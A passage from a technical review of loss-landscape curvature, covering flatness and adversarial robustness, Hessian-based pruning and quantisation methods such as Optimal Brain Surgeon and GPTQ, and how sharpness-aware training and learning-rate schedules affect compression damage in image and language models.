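| Label smoothing | 8.0% | 61.2% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| SiLU activation | 5.6% | 60.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 | 53.7% |
| Weight averaging | 10.0% | 60.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 | 53.0% |
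| Entropy-SGD | 46.1% | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| TRADES | 15.8% | 56.7% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
| AWP | 43.1% | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| AutoAugment | 47.9% | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5% |
| Extra unlabelled images | 43.2% | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |

The general trend is clear, but it has exceptions. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation function (SiLU, GeLU or Mish) made the network sharper on the average-case measure but flatter on the worst-case one, and slightly reduced the robust error. Stutz and colleagues write that these functions seem to improve flatness, but their figures support this only for the worst-case measure. Entropy-SGD, a training algorithm designed to find flat regions, gave the lowest average-case sharpness of all, yet its robust error was 4.3 points higher than AWP's.

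The correlation of 0.85 is also with the robust loss, which can fall without the network resisting more attacks. Giving ten classes equal probability produces a loss of 2.3, but overfitted networks reach robust losses of around 4 because they are very confident in wrong answers. Reducing that confidence lowers the loss but needn't correct the answers. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, nearly halved average-case sharpness but lowered the robust error by only 1.6 points. Confident mistakes probably raise sharpness too, since the same relative change in the scores moves the loss further when the scores are large. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect confidence rather than resistance to attack.

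### What early stopping accounts for

At the end of training, AWP's robust error was 8.5 points lower than that of plain adversarial training. With early stopping for both, the difference was one point. Early stopping alone lowered plain adversarial training's robust error to 54.6%, close to the 54.3% that AWP had at the end of training.

The same pattern holds across the 19 methods in the paper's main results. Average-case sharpness at the end of training has a correlation of 0.66 with the final robust error, but about zero with the robust error after early stopping. Sharpness at the end of training thus seems to indicate how badly a network has overfitted, and is a poor predictor of how robust it was at its best.

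This doesn't rule out a causal role for flatness. Stutz and colleagues found that the early-stopped networks were flatter than the final ones, so early stopping may work partly by keeping the network in a flat region. Early stopping also limits how closely the network fits the attacked training images, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects. AWP's advantage over early-stopped networks is better evidence for flatness, but it is only a few points.

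### SAM without adversarial examples

If flatness of the ordinary loss were enough, SAM should make networks robust even if they train on no adversarial examples. *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* tests this with ResNet-18 and averages the results over three runs. The AutoAttack figures below are for input changes with a total length of up to 32/255.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, attacked |
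|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (SGD) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.4% | 43.6% | 77.7% | 19.6% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 per colour value | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, total length 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved robustness without reducing ordinary accuracy, but the networks it trained were still far less robust than adversarially trained ones. The gains were smaller for other architectures, at 2.4 points for a wide residual network and 2.9 for a vision transformer.

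These attacks are weak. The length limit of 32/255 is a quarter of the one researchers commonly use, and the paper's attacks that limit the change to each colour value allow only 1/255 instead of the usual 8/255. The results therefore don't show that SAM protects a network against attacks of the usual strength. The paper also gives two AutoAttack figures for SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% and 57.8%, so at least one is wrong.

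The paper recommends SAM as a substitute for adversarial training when ordinary accuracy matters more, but its results suggest that adversarial training with changes of length 16/255 is a better compromise. On CIFAR-100, this gave 57.9% accuracy under attack, more than twice SAM's best result in the table. Accuracy on ordinary images was 74.3%, only 2.2 points lower than with ordinary training. Adversarial training does take much more computation than SAM.

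A simple linear model in the paper also predicts a small effect from SAM. Each input has one reliable feature, which an attacker can't reverse, and many weak features whose average strength is η. Adversarial training with input changes of size ε multiplies the classifier's reliance on the reliable feature, relative to the weak ones, by η/(η − ε). SAM with weight changes of size ρ multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ² when ρ is small. With η = 0.1, adversarial training at ε = 0.05 doubles this relative reliance, while SAM at ρ = 0.05 raises it by less than 0.2%.

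Even where SAM helps, flatness may not be the reason. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM often made networks sharper on measures that account for rescaling.

### Flatness from data augmentation

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, reverse the argument, going from robustness to flatness. They argue that if training lowers the loss on all inputs close to each image, the loss should also be flat in the weights, because a small weight change has the same effect as some small input change. The matching input change can differ between images, since the loss is low for all small input changes. However, a defence based on flatness needs flat weights to produce robustness, which this argument doesn't show.

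The results of their experiments were mixed. On CIFAR-10, three kinds of augmentation that produce some images close to the originals (AugMix, RandAugment and PixMix) made networks flatter on all three of their measures. The error fell from 77.7% to between 65.2% and 76.3% under PGD attacks that limit the total length of the change, but rose from 98.5% to over 99% under attacks that limit the change to each colour value. On TinyImageNet, the augmentations also made networks flatter, but the error under length-limited attacks rose from 57.9% to between 58.9% and 63.6%.

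### Fine-tuning vision-language models

Researchers have also trained larger models for flatness. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images with text, on ImageNet. Their method, GRACE, trains small LoRA matrices on adversarial examples while perturbing the weights, allowing more varied perturbations in layers with higher curvature. It also penalises differences between the model's internal features for ordinary images, for attacked images and under perturbed weights.

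GRACE reached 74.2% accuracy on ordinary images and 25.4% under attacks of up to 4/255. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 74.9% and 0%, and an earlier adversarial method, TeCoA, gave 52.5% and 24.4%. The largest Hessian eigenvalue with GRACE was less than half that with ordinary fine-tuning, but only slightly lower than with TeCoA, so adversarial training alone could account for most of the flattening.

A version of TeCoA with LoRA matched GRACE on the paper's average adversarial score, 22.5% against 22.4%, but its ordinary accuracy was only 60.0%. GRACE's main advantage is that it preserves ordinary accuracy. Removing the adjustment for each layer's curvature from a version of GRACE without the feature penalty lowered the average adversarial score from 22.2% to 17.2%, which is the best evidence that curvature matters. Chopra and colleagues used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, so the full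 set might lower all of these scores.

### A sharper network that was more robust

*On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (Cao, Yuan and Sayed, 2025) compares ways of splitting adversarial training across 16 simulated machines. In centralised training, all the machines update one shared network, which amounts to using a very large batch. In decentralised training, each machine updates its own copy and averages it with its neighbours' copies. The paper's theory predicts that decentralised training leaves sharp minima faster, and so favours flatter ones, if the batches are large and the attacks mild.

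For attacks of up to 3/255 on CIFAR-10, the decentralised networks were flatter and more robust. With 128 images per machine, a decentralised method called diffusion reached 68.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 59.6% for centralised training. At 8/255, the diffusion network was noticeably sharper than the centralised one but still more robust, at 38.7% against 35.9%.

Cao and colleagues attribute this result to how well each network had learned its task. At 8/255, the centrally trained network had a much higher training error and classified only 71.4% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 84.4% for the network trained by diffusion. Cao and colleagues judged flatness from plots of the robust loss along random directions, which Stutz and colleagues consider an unreliable guide. Still, the explanation fits Wu and colleagues' finding that flatness does little to help a network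 that has not learned to resist attacks on its training data.

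## How does curvature decide which weights can be removed or rounded?

A developer compressing a network looks for the changes that increase the loss least. Deleting or rounding a weight changes it by a known amount, so the developer can put that change into the second-order expansion of the loss and estimate the increase in advance.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Deleting weight i changes it by −wᵢ. If the gradient is zero, the expansion gives a rise in loss of ½·Hᵢᵢ·wᵢ². Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, proposed deleting the weights for which this rise is smallest. This can mean keeping a small weight with high curvature and deleting a larger one with low curvature. They computed only the diagonal of the Hessian, which takes about as much work as computing the gradient. They estimated the rise from deleting several weights by adding the rises from deleting each one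 alone, which ignores interactions between weights.

Optimal Brain Damage tested its rule, which deletes the weights whose removal is predicted to raise the loss least, on a 2,578-weight network that read handwritten zip code digits. The loss rose much less than when the smallest weights were deleted. The predicted rise matched the actual one for up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. Beyond that, the interactions between weights and the higher-order terms became too large to ignore. After retraining, the network performed almost as well with 1,500 fewer weights.

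### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the whole Hessian and let the remaining weights adjust. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the cheapest change u that deletes weight q:

1. Minimise ½uᵀHu, subject to u_q = −w_q.
2. Introduce a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint and set the derivatives to zero. This gives u = −λ·H⁻¹e_q, where e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere.
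3. The constraint then requires λ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq, so u is −w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq times column q of H⁻¹.
4. Putting u back into ½uᵀHu gives a cost of w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq).

This increase in loss is never larger than the increase without adjusting the remaining weights. For example, two weights w = (0.8, 1) might have the Hessian H = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], whose inverse is H⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [−1, 2]].

| Deleted weight | Size | Cost without adjustment | Cost with adjustment | Weights after adjustment |
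|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | (0, 1.8) |
| Second | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | (1.3, 0) |

Pruning by size removes the first weight, but both curvature rules remove the second. Deleting both weights raises the loss by 1.94, whereas the increases from deleting each one alone, without adjusting the other, add up to only 1.14. The diagonal approximation misses this difference because it ignores interactions between weights.

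Hassibi and Stork found large interactions between weights in every problem they studied. One problem was XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. In a trained network with nine weights, pruning by size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each removed a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve XOR, and retraining couldn't repair the other two. On three small logic benchmarks, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no change in accuracy.

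The drawback is the size of H⁻¹. It has about 31 million entries for a network with 5,546 weights, one of the larger ones that Hassibi and Stork pruned. Applying the rule to all of a language model's weights at once is infeasible.

### The expected cost of rounding

Suppose a developer rounds every weight to a grid with step s. If each error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −s/2 and s/2, its mean is zero and its variance is s²/12. If the errors of different weights are also uncorrelated, they act like random noise with a standard deviation of s/√12. The approximation for average-case sharpness, ½σ²·tr(H), then gives an expected rise in loss of

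½ · (s²/12) · tr(H) = s²·tr(H)/24

This assumes a zero gradient and a step small enough for the expansion to hold.

With b bits, the grid has 2ᵇ values and 2ᵇ − 1 steps across its range. Going from 8 bits to 4 over the same range cuts the number of steps from 255 to 15, so each step is 17 times larger and the expected rise is 289 times larger. Going from 4 bits to 2 multiplies the expected rise by another 25.

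The assumption about the size of the errors can hold even at 2 bits. It predicts a squared error of about 25% of the squared weights when the weights have a bell-shaped distribution and are split into groups of 128, each with its own range. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) measured 25% in three language models after transforming the weights to make their distribution roughly bell-shaped.

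### GPTQ and SparseGPT

*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) made the Optimal Brain Surgeon rule practical for large language models by giving each layer its own loss. If W is the layer's weight matrix, Ŵ the rounded version and X the layer's inputs on some sample text, the loss is ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared change in the layer's output. This loss is exactly quadratic in the weights and has zero gradient at the original ones, so the second-order expansion has no error. The remaining approximation is the assumption that preserving each layer's output also preserves the network's predictions.

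For the weights that feed one output, the Hessian of this loss is H = 2XXᵀ. It depends only on the inputs, so it is the same for every output of the layer. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, H has 17 million entries, compared with 280 trillion for the layer's full Hessian.

The H in the two-weight example comes from the input vectors (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). The original weights (0.8, 1) give outputs of 1.3 and 0.5. The surgeon's weights (1.3, 0) give 1.3 and 0, so the first output is unchanged and the second has a squared error of 0.25.

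Hassibi and Stork had already noted that their rule can fix a weight at any value, not only zero, so it works for rounding too. GPTQ proceeds as follows:

1. Run 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, through the network and compute H from the layer's inputs. Add 1% of the average diagonal entry to the diagonal to keep the inverse numerically stable.
2. Round the first column of W, which holds the weights for the first input.
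3. Adjust all the unrounded columns by the surgeon's rule to compensate.
4. Repeat for each column in turn, then continue through the network, using inputs from the partly rounded model.

Suppose both weights in the example are 0.4 and must become whole numbers. Rounding to nearest gives (0, 0) and a squared error of 0.4. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, raises the second to 0.8 to compensate, and then rounds it to 1. This reduces the error to 0.1, even though the second weight has moved by 0.6 instead of 0.4. This helps explain how some of the random roundings that Nagel and colleagues tried could beat rounding to nearest.

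An earlier version of the method picked the best order in which to round the weights for each output separately. Frantar and colleagues found that a single fixed order works almost as well and lets all the outputs share the same inverse Hessian. With this and other savings, GPTQ rounded OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, in about four hours on one GPU.

*SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) applies the same procedure to pruning. For each block of 128 columns, it chooses which weights to delete using Optimal Brain Surgeon's estimate of the error each deletion would cause, and it adjusts the remaining weights. The table gives OPT-175B's perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better. The original model's perplexity is about 8.3.

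| Compression | Rounding to nearest, or pruning by size | Surgeon's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 3 bits | 7,300 | 8.68 |
| Half the weights deleted | 43,000 | 8.21 |

The slight improvement from deleting half the weights seems specific to this test text. Deleting weights hurts smaller models more. For the version with 2.7 billion weights, perplexity rose from 12.5 to 13.5.

Wanda, a simple pruning method for language models, is a modern counterpart to Optimal Brain Damage. It ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of its input. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAFE* that this amounts to using the diagonal Hessian of the layer's output error.

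### Which methods lead now?

GPTQ treats every change in a layer's output as equally harmful, but some changes affect the final prediction more than others. Most of its successors try to correct this:

- **GPTAQ** also compensates for the errors that earlier layers have introduced.
- **GuidedQuant** gives each token's inputs a weight in H that depends on how strongly the final loss responds to the layer's output at that token.
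- **YAQA** measures curvature by the change in the whole model's predictions, and approximates it with a product of two smaller matrices.
- **G²PTQ** works on blocks of several layers, and recomputes both the gradient and H before rounding each block.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *G2PTQ*, compared several of these methods on Llama 3 8B. The table gives average accuracy on seven sets of common-sense questions. The original model scores 69.8%.

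| Method | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to nearest | 66.0% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| GPTQ | 68.4% | 64.6% | 38.6% |
| GPTAQ | 68.7% | 65.7% | 42.4% |
| GuidedQuant | 68.8% | 66.0% | 43.2% |
| G²PTQ, most frequent updates | 69.4% | 66.6% | 51.2% |

At 4 bits, GPTQ is already within 1.4 points of the original model, so better curvature estimates can recover little more. *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) still rates GPTQ and AWQ as the strongest options when only the weights need rounding. AWQ rescales the weights that multiply large inputs. The newer methods matter more at 2 bits, although G²PTQ takes about five times as long as GPTQ.

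All the methods in that table use evenly spaced grids, but at 2 bits the choice of grid matters a lot. A *codebook* rounds several weights together to the nearest entry in a list of allowed combinations. On Llama 3.1 8B, rounding each weight separately to the best possible set of four values left a squared error of 11.8% of the squared weights, while a codebook for eight weights at a time left 8.0%. Sukthanker and colleagues tested 2-bit compression on Phi-4-mini, a small language model that scores 71.0% on question answering before compression. YAQA with a codebook scored 61.8%, and briefly retraining only the codebook raised this to 63.8%. The best method that rounded weights separately also involved training, and it reached 57.3%. Even with a codebook, the 2-bit model kept only about half of its original accuracy on tasks that require longer answers.

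The role of the gradient is less clear. *First-Order Error Matters* adds a gradient term to GPTQ's adjustment, which raised the score of a 3-bit Llama 3 70B on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, from 51.7% to 74.9%, compared with 78.6% for the original model. But the paper's explanation for the gain is doubtful. After each adjustment, GPTQ's unrounded weights are already the best possible given the rounded ones, so the gradient of the layer's loss with respect to them is zero. The paper estimates the gradient from how far the weights have moved and gets a nonzero value, so the extra term may help for some other reason.

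G²PTQ's loss covers a whole block, so its gradient can be nonzero. Using that gradient safely requires limiting the size of the adjustment. Without a limit, the perplexity of a small 3-bit model rose from 16 to more than a trillion.

### More bits for sensitive layers

The rounding formula also suggests how to divide a fixed number of bits between layers. Suppose two layers have the same number of weights, all between −0.75 and 0.75, and their Hessian traces are 100 and 1.

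| Bits for the sharp layer | Bits for the flat layer | Expected rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.012 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.013 |

Moving one bit per weight from the flat layer to the sharp one cuts the expected rise in loss by almost three quarters without using more memory. Moving a second bit doesn't reduce the rise further, because rounding the flat layer then causes most of it. Each extra bit cuts a layer's expected rise about fourfold, so among layers with the same range, a layer should get one extra bit for every fourfold increase in its trace per weight.

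*Mixed Precision Post Training Quantization of Neural Networks with Sensitivity Guided Search* (2023) ranks layers by their Hessian trace, estimated with Hutchinson's method. The ranking avoids the need to test every combination of precisions, of which there are about 7 × 10²³ for 50 layers with three options each. A binary search through the ranked layers can instead find how many of them can drop to a lower precision before accuracy falls too far.

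The trace leaves out interactions between layers. *Augmenting Hessians with Inter-Layer Dependencies for Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization* (2023) adds them to the ranking and reports faster networks at high accuracy, especially for the image classifier MobileNetV2 and the language model BERT. It also reports that a different search procedure, even when starting from layers in random order, did better than the halving search with a Hessian ranking, so the choice of search may matter more than the ranking.

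Interactions between layers may also be modest in language models. When Hu and colleagues rounded each of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers to 4 bits on its own, the rises in loss added up to 0.093, compared with 0.100 when they rounded all the layers together. The difference is only 7%, though they take it as a warning against measuring layers separately.

### Where the expansion breaks

The expansion becomes unreliable when the perturbation is large. The KL divergence between the original and rounded models' predictions is a good test of this. It is zero and has zero gradient when the weights are unchanged, so it should grow with the square of the rounding step. Going from 4 bits to 3 roughly doubles the step, so the divergence should increase four or five times. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3 8B, it rose almost tenfold with rounding to nearest, from 0.145 to 1.42. With GPTQ it rose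 only 3.4 times, from 0.050 to 0.169, so the expansion can still be fairly accurate if the rounding avoids the harmful directions.

Hu and colleagues avoid the expansion by averaging the gradient at points along the line from the original weights to the rounded ones. With 32 points, this predicted that the loss would rise by 0.1026, and it actually rose by 0.1024. The method requires the rounded weights, so it can't be used to choose the initial rounding, but it can identify which weights to restore to higher precision afterwards.

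The rounding formula fails when errors are correlated, even if the expansion holds. If every weight moves by the same amount c, the rise is ½c² times the sum of all the entries of H, not just the diagonal ones. For 1,000 inputs that always rise and fall together, that sum is 1,000 times the trace. This is probably why rounding all the weights up reduced ResNet18's accuracy to chance in Nagel and colleagues' experiment. With such inputs, even an average error of a hundredth of a step would more than double the expected rise. *Efficiently Training A Flat Neural Network Before It has been Quantizated* (Xia, Pang and Deng, 2025) reports that real rounding errors have a nonzero average.

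Extreme weights cause trouble by stretching the grid. One weight ten times as large as the rest of its group makes the step about ten times larger, and the expected rise about 100 times larger. Developers have several remedies:

- **Smaller groups.** With 2-bit weights, cutting the group size from 128 to 32 lowered OPT-175B's perplexity from 9.58 to 8.94. The extra grids raise the average storage from about 2.2 to 2.6 bits per weight.
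- **Exceptions.** *Taming Sensitive Weights* (2024) describes methods that keep the few weights with the highest curvature in 16 bits.
- **Rotation.** Multiplying the weights by a rotation matrix and the inputs by its inverse leaves the output unchanged, but spreads extreme values over many weights.

Some developers also round activations, the signals that pass between layers. A formula that covers only the weights then leaves out much of the damage. Xia and colleagues found that activation errors in vision transformers were sometimes more than 100 times as large as weight errors. Rotation helps here too. With weights and activations both at 4 bits, *Budget-Aware Compression Pipeline for Single-GPU LLM Inference* reports a perplexity of 220 for SmoothQuant, which shifts extreme values from the activations to the weights. QuaRot, which uses rotations, had a perplexity of 12 on one Llama model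 and 17 on another.

Both classic rules assume that training has reached a minimum. Away from a minimum, a diagonal entry of the Hessian can be negative, and Optimal Brain Damage would then predict that deleting the weight lowers the loss. Hassibi and Stork avoid this by building the Hessian from products of output gradients, which can't give negative curvature. But a network can become harder to round as it gets closer to a minimum. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) found that in language models with up to 32 billion weights, the damage from rounding rose sharply late in training, as the learning rate fell and the loss improved.

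## Do flatter networks lose less when they are quantised or pruned?

If rounding errors behave like random noise, halving a network's Hessian trace should halve the expected rise in loss for a given rounding step. The effect of pruning is harder to predict from the curvature at the trained weights, because deleting a weight is often too large a change for that curvature to describe. Researchers have tested whether flatter networks lose less by flattening networks before compressing them, and by tracking how the damage from rounding changes during training.

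### SAM before compression

In *Train Flat, Then Compress*, Na, Mehta and Strubell (2022) fine-tuned BERT-base, a language model from 2018, on eight language-understanding tasks and one question-answering task. They trained using Adam, with and without SAM, and repeated each run three times. They then rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits without retraining. The table gives accuracy on four of the tasks.

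| Task | Adam, original | Adam, 8 bits | SAM, original | SAM, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, whether one sentence implies another | 84.4% | 78.2% | 84.7% | 83.5% |
| RTE, the same question with far fewer examples | 67.6% | 56.8% | 67.9% | 65.7% |
| QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question | 91.5% | 89.1% | 91.3% | 89.8% |
| SST-2, positive or negative reviews | 92.7% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 92.4% |

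The SAM networks lost less than the Adam networks on all eight language-understanding tasks, but the biggest gains, on MNLI and RTE, are uncertain. On those two tasks, the 8-bit Adam networks' scores had a standard deviation of four points or more across three runs, so one bad run could account for much of the difference.

The team used Keskar and colleagues' sharpness measure and confirmed that SAM generally gave flatter networks. But the tasks where SAM reduced sharpness most weren't those where it helped most. On STS-B, a sentence-similarity task, sharpness fell from 161 to 46, but the number of points lost to rounding fell only from 2.5 to 2.2. On MNLI, sharpness fell from 28 to 14, and the number of points lost fell from 6.2 to 1.2.

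SAM also helped with pruning. Na and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in steps of 10% of the total, and after each step they reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values and trained again. With 70% of the weights deleted, accuracy on the MNLI test set was 83.2% with SAM and 82.3% with Adam. This doesn't directly test flatness, because they retrained the network after every deletion. SAM could have helped by changing which weights were kept, or by training those weights better.

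To separate these effects, the team chose the surviving weights with one method and retrained them with the other. On RTE, after retraining with Adam, the weights selected with SAM reached 70.2% accuracy and those selected with Adam reached 63.7%. On QNLI, the selection method made almost no difference (89.1% against 89.0%), but retraining Adam's selection with SAM raised accuracy to 89.5%. To test flatness more directly, the team also pruned networks once without retraining them. Neither kind of network lost much accuracy until about 30% of the weights were gone, and the SAM networks lost less beyond that.

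Flatness may not be the whole reason for these gains. Networks made by averaging the weights from several points late in training also beat Adam-trained networks on all eight tasks after pruning. But when Na and colleagues measured sharpness in a smaller box around the pruned weights, the averaged networks were sharper than the Adam-trained ones on four of the tasks. The team declines to make strong claims about flat minima in general.

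### Training on compressed weights

SAM protects a network against the weight change that raises the loss fastest, but pruning moves the weights in a different direction. Peste, Vladu and colleagues (2022), in *CrAM*, therefore put the compression itself into the training step. One update of their main method, CrAM⁺, goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights and move a small step uphill, as in SAM.
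2. Compress the moved weights, for instance by deleting the smallest 70%.
3. Compute the gradient at the compressed weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the sum of the two gradients.

The team fine-tuned BERT-base to answer questions about a passage, then deleted the smallest weights in one step, without retraining. The table gives the F1 score, which measures how much of the right answer the model finds. Adam ran for twice as many passes through the data as the other methods, to compensate for the extra gradients they compute.

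| Weights deleted | Adam | SAM | CrAM⁺, always deleting 50% in training | CrAM⁺, deleting a random share in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.7 |
| 50% | 80.0 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 |
| 60% | 32.5 | 33.4 | 84.6 | 88.1 |
| 70% | 9.6 | 10.1 | 25.3 | 86.8 |
| 80% | 8.1 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 82.5 |

With 60% of weights deleted, SAM adds less than one point to Adam's score, while CrAM⁺ adds more than 55. This tolerance can be limited to deletion levels close to those used in training. A model trained only with 50% deletion did well at 50% and 60%, but its score collapsed at 70%.

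A network can become easier to prune without becoming flatter. Suppose a single linear unit outputs v₁ + v₂ and should output 1. The loss is ½(v₁ + v₂ − 1)², which has the same Hessian everywhere. The weights (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0) both have zero loss and are equally flat, so SAM does not favour either. Deleting the smaller weight raises the loss by 0.08 in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second.

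Repeated CrAM⁺ updates move the weights from the first setting, (0.6, 0.4), to the second, (1, 0). At the first setting the ordinary gradient is zero, so there is no uphill step. Deleting the smaller weight leaves an output of 0.6, and a gradient step from there raises v₁. Applying this gradient only to the surviving weight, with a learning rate of 0.1, gives (0.64, 0.4). The full output is now slightly too high, so the next update also lowers v₂, giving (0.672, 0.396).

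SAM did somewhat better in image classifiers. Peste and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 on ImageNet for ten passes, then deleted 80% of its weights. Accuracy was 53.1% after ordinary training, 57.8% after SAM and 73.5% after CrAM⁺ with random shares. In all three cases, they measured accuracy after correcting the network's normalisation statistics with 1,000 training images, which takes little compute.

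### Adding flatness to a pruning method

Lee and colleagues built SAM into their pruning method, SAFE, instead of using it before pruning. SAFE keeps two sets of weights. SAM trains the first, and the second is the closest set to it that has the permitted number of nonzero weights. A penalty gradually pulls the first set towards the second, so deleting weights at the end changes the network little. For language models, they apply SAFE to one block of layers at a time and minimise the change in the block's output.

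The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for Llama 3 8B, which scores 6.23 before pruning. ALPS also gradually pulls the weights towards a sparse set.

| Method | 50% deleted | 60% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT | 9.36 | 15.46 |
| Wanda | 9.71 | 22.06 |
| ALPS | 9.05 | 14.03 |
| SAFE, keeping the largest weights | 9.59 | 15.90 |
| SAFE, ranking weights by Wanda's score | 8.62 | 12.18 |

Here the rule for choosing which weights to keep mattered more than flatness. SAFE beat ALPS only when it ranked weights by Wanda's score, except on Llama 2 7B with 60% of its weights deleted. There, SAFE also won when it kept the largest weights, with a perplexity of 9.20 against 9.55 for ALPS.

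Lee and colleagues also question why CrAM⁺ works. They deleted 99% of the weights of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10. CrAM⁺ had 88.8% accuracy, but a version that used only the gradient at the compressed weights had 45.2%, with large differences between runs. They suspect that the benefit comes mainly from adding the two gradients and less from the uphill step borrowed from SAM. Adding the gradient at the pruned weights to SAFE raised its accuracy from 87.5% to 89.1%.

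### The choice of optimiser

In *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested SAM with several base optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates. They continued training two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, then rounded the models' weights to 4 bits with AWQ. One optimiser, Muon, reshapes the update to each weight matrix so that it is equally strong in every direction. Their most effective variant, FP-SOMA, adds a SAM-style step to Muon. This step perturbs the weights using the part of the current gradient that differs from the recent average.

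| Optimiser for Pythia-70M | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, 4 bits | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% |
| Muon with FP-SOMA | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20% |
| AdamW | 34.03 | 37.81 | 11.12% |
| AdamW with SAM | 33.80 | 37.34 | 10.46% |
| SGD | 37.77 | 43.24 | 14.46% |
| SGD with SAM | 37.82 | 43.33 | 14.56% |

FP-SOMA's improvement of 0.76 percentage points is larger than the standard deviation between runs, which is about 0.27 points. But it is much smaller than the 3.5-point gap between Muon and SGD, and SAM didn't help SGD at all.

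A smaller rise in perplexity after quantisation doesn't always mean a better compressed model. On GPT-2 small, perplexity rose by 3.42% with FP-SOMA and 3.98% with Muon, but the 4-bit models had almost identical perplexities, at 23.86 and 23.87. FP-SOMA's rise was smaller only because its model was slightly worse before quantisation.

Across these experiments, general-purpose flattening usually reduces the damage from compression, but often only a little. Practising the exact compression helps far more.

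### Damage rises as the learning rate falls

A network's tolerance of rounding also changes during ordinary training. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by the end of training. A *cosine schedule* lowers it along a smooth curve throughout the run, while a *warmup–stable–decay schedule* holds it constant for most of the run and then lowers it quickly.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues used GPTQ to round the weights of hundreds of intermediate checkpoints of openly released language models to 3 and 4 bits, and measured the rise in loss as a fraction of the original loss. The models had up to 32 billion weights, and the longest training run used 15 trillion tokens.

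SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights, shows the pattern most clearly. While its learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens, the damage from rounding increased early on and then barely changed. The damage jumped as the learning rate fell. In the OLMo 2 models, the damage rose slowly during a cosine learning-rate schedule and sharply during the short, steep decay that followed.

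SmolLM3's later training stages also affected the damage, so the learning rate is not the only influence. Training on longer documents reduced the damage, training on reasoning data increased it a lot, and training the model to follow instructions and preferences reduced it again.

### Training data or learning rate?

Kumar and colleagues (2024) and Ouyang and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that rounding does more damage to models trained on more tokens, and they attributed the extra damage to the amount of training data. If they are right, post-training quantisation would become less useful as developers train on larger datasets.

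Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that these papers mixed up the effects of data and learning rate. Ouyang and colleagues compared versions of a model saved at different points during training. If the learning rate is falling, a later version has been trained on more data, but its learning rate is also lower, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

To separate them, the team trained a model with 160 million weights at a constant learning rate for up to 100 billion tokens. At 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, they copied the model and finished training the copy with a quick decay of the learning rate. Rounding to 4 bits did similar damage to all the finished models, although the longest run used about eight times as much data as the shortest. The quantisation methods AWQ and LLM.int8() gave similar trends.

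They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with both schedules. With the cosine schedule, damage grew with the amount of data, as in the original. With a constant learning rate followed by a decay, the damage grew more slowly in a model with 70 million weights and didn't grow at all in one with 160 million.

These results show that training on more data doesn't necessarily make a model harder to round. The amount of data may still matter, since damage grew in the smaller model and rose slightly even while the learning rate was constant. The controlled runs also used far smaller models than developers deploy. The released models are much larger, but each was trained only once, so there is no version trained on the same schedule with less data to compare it with.

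### Is curvature the reason?

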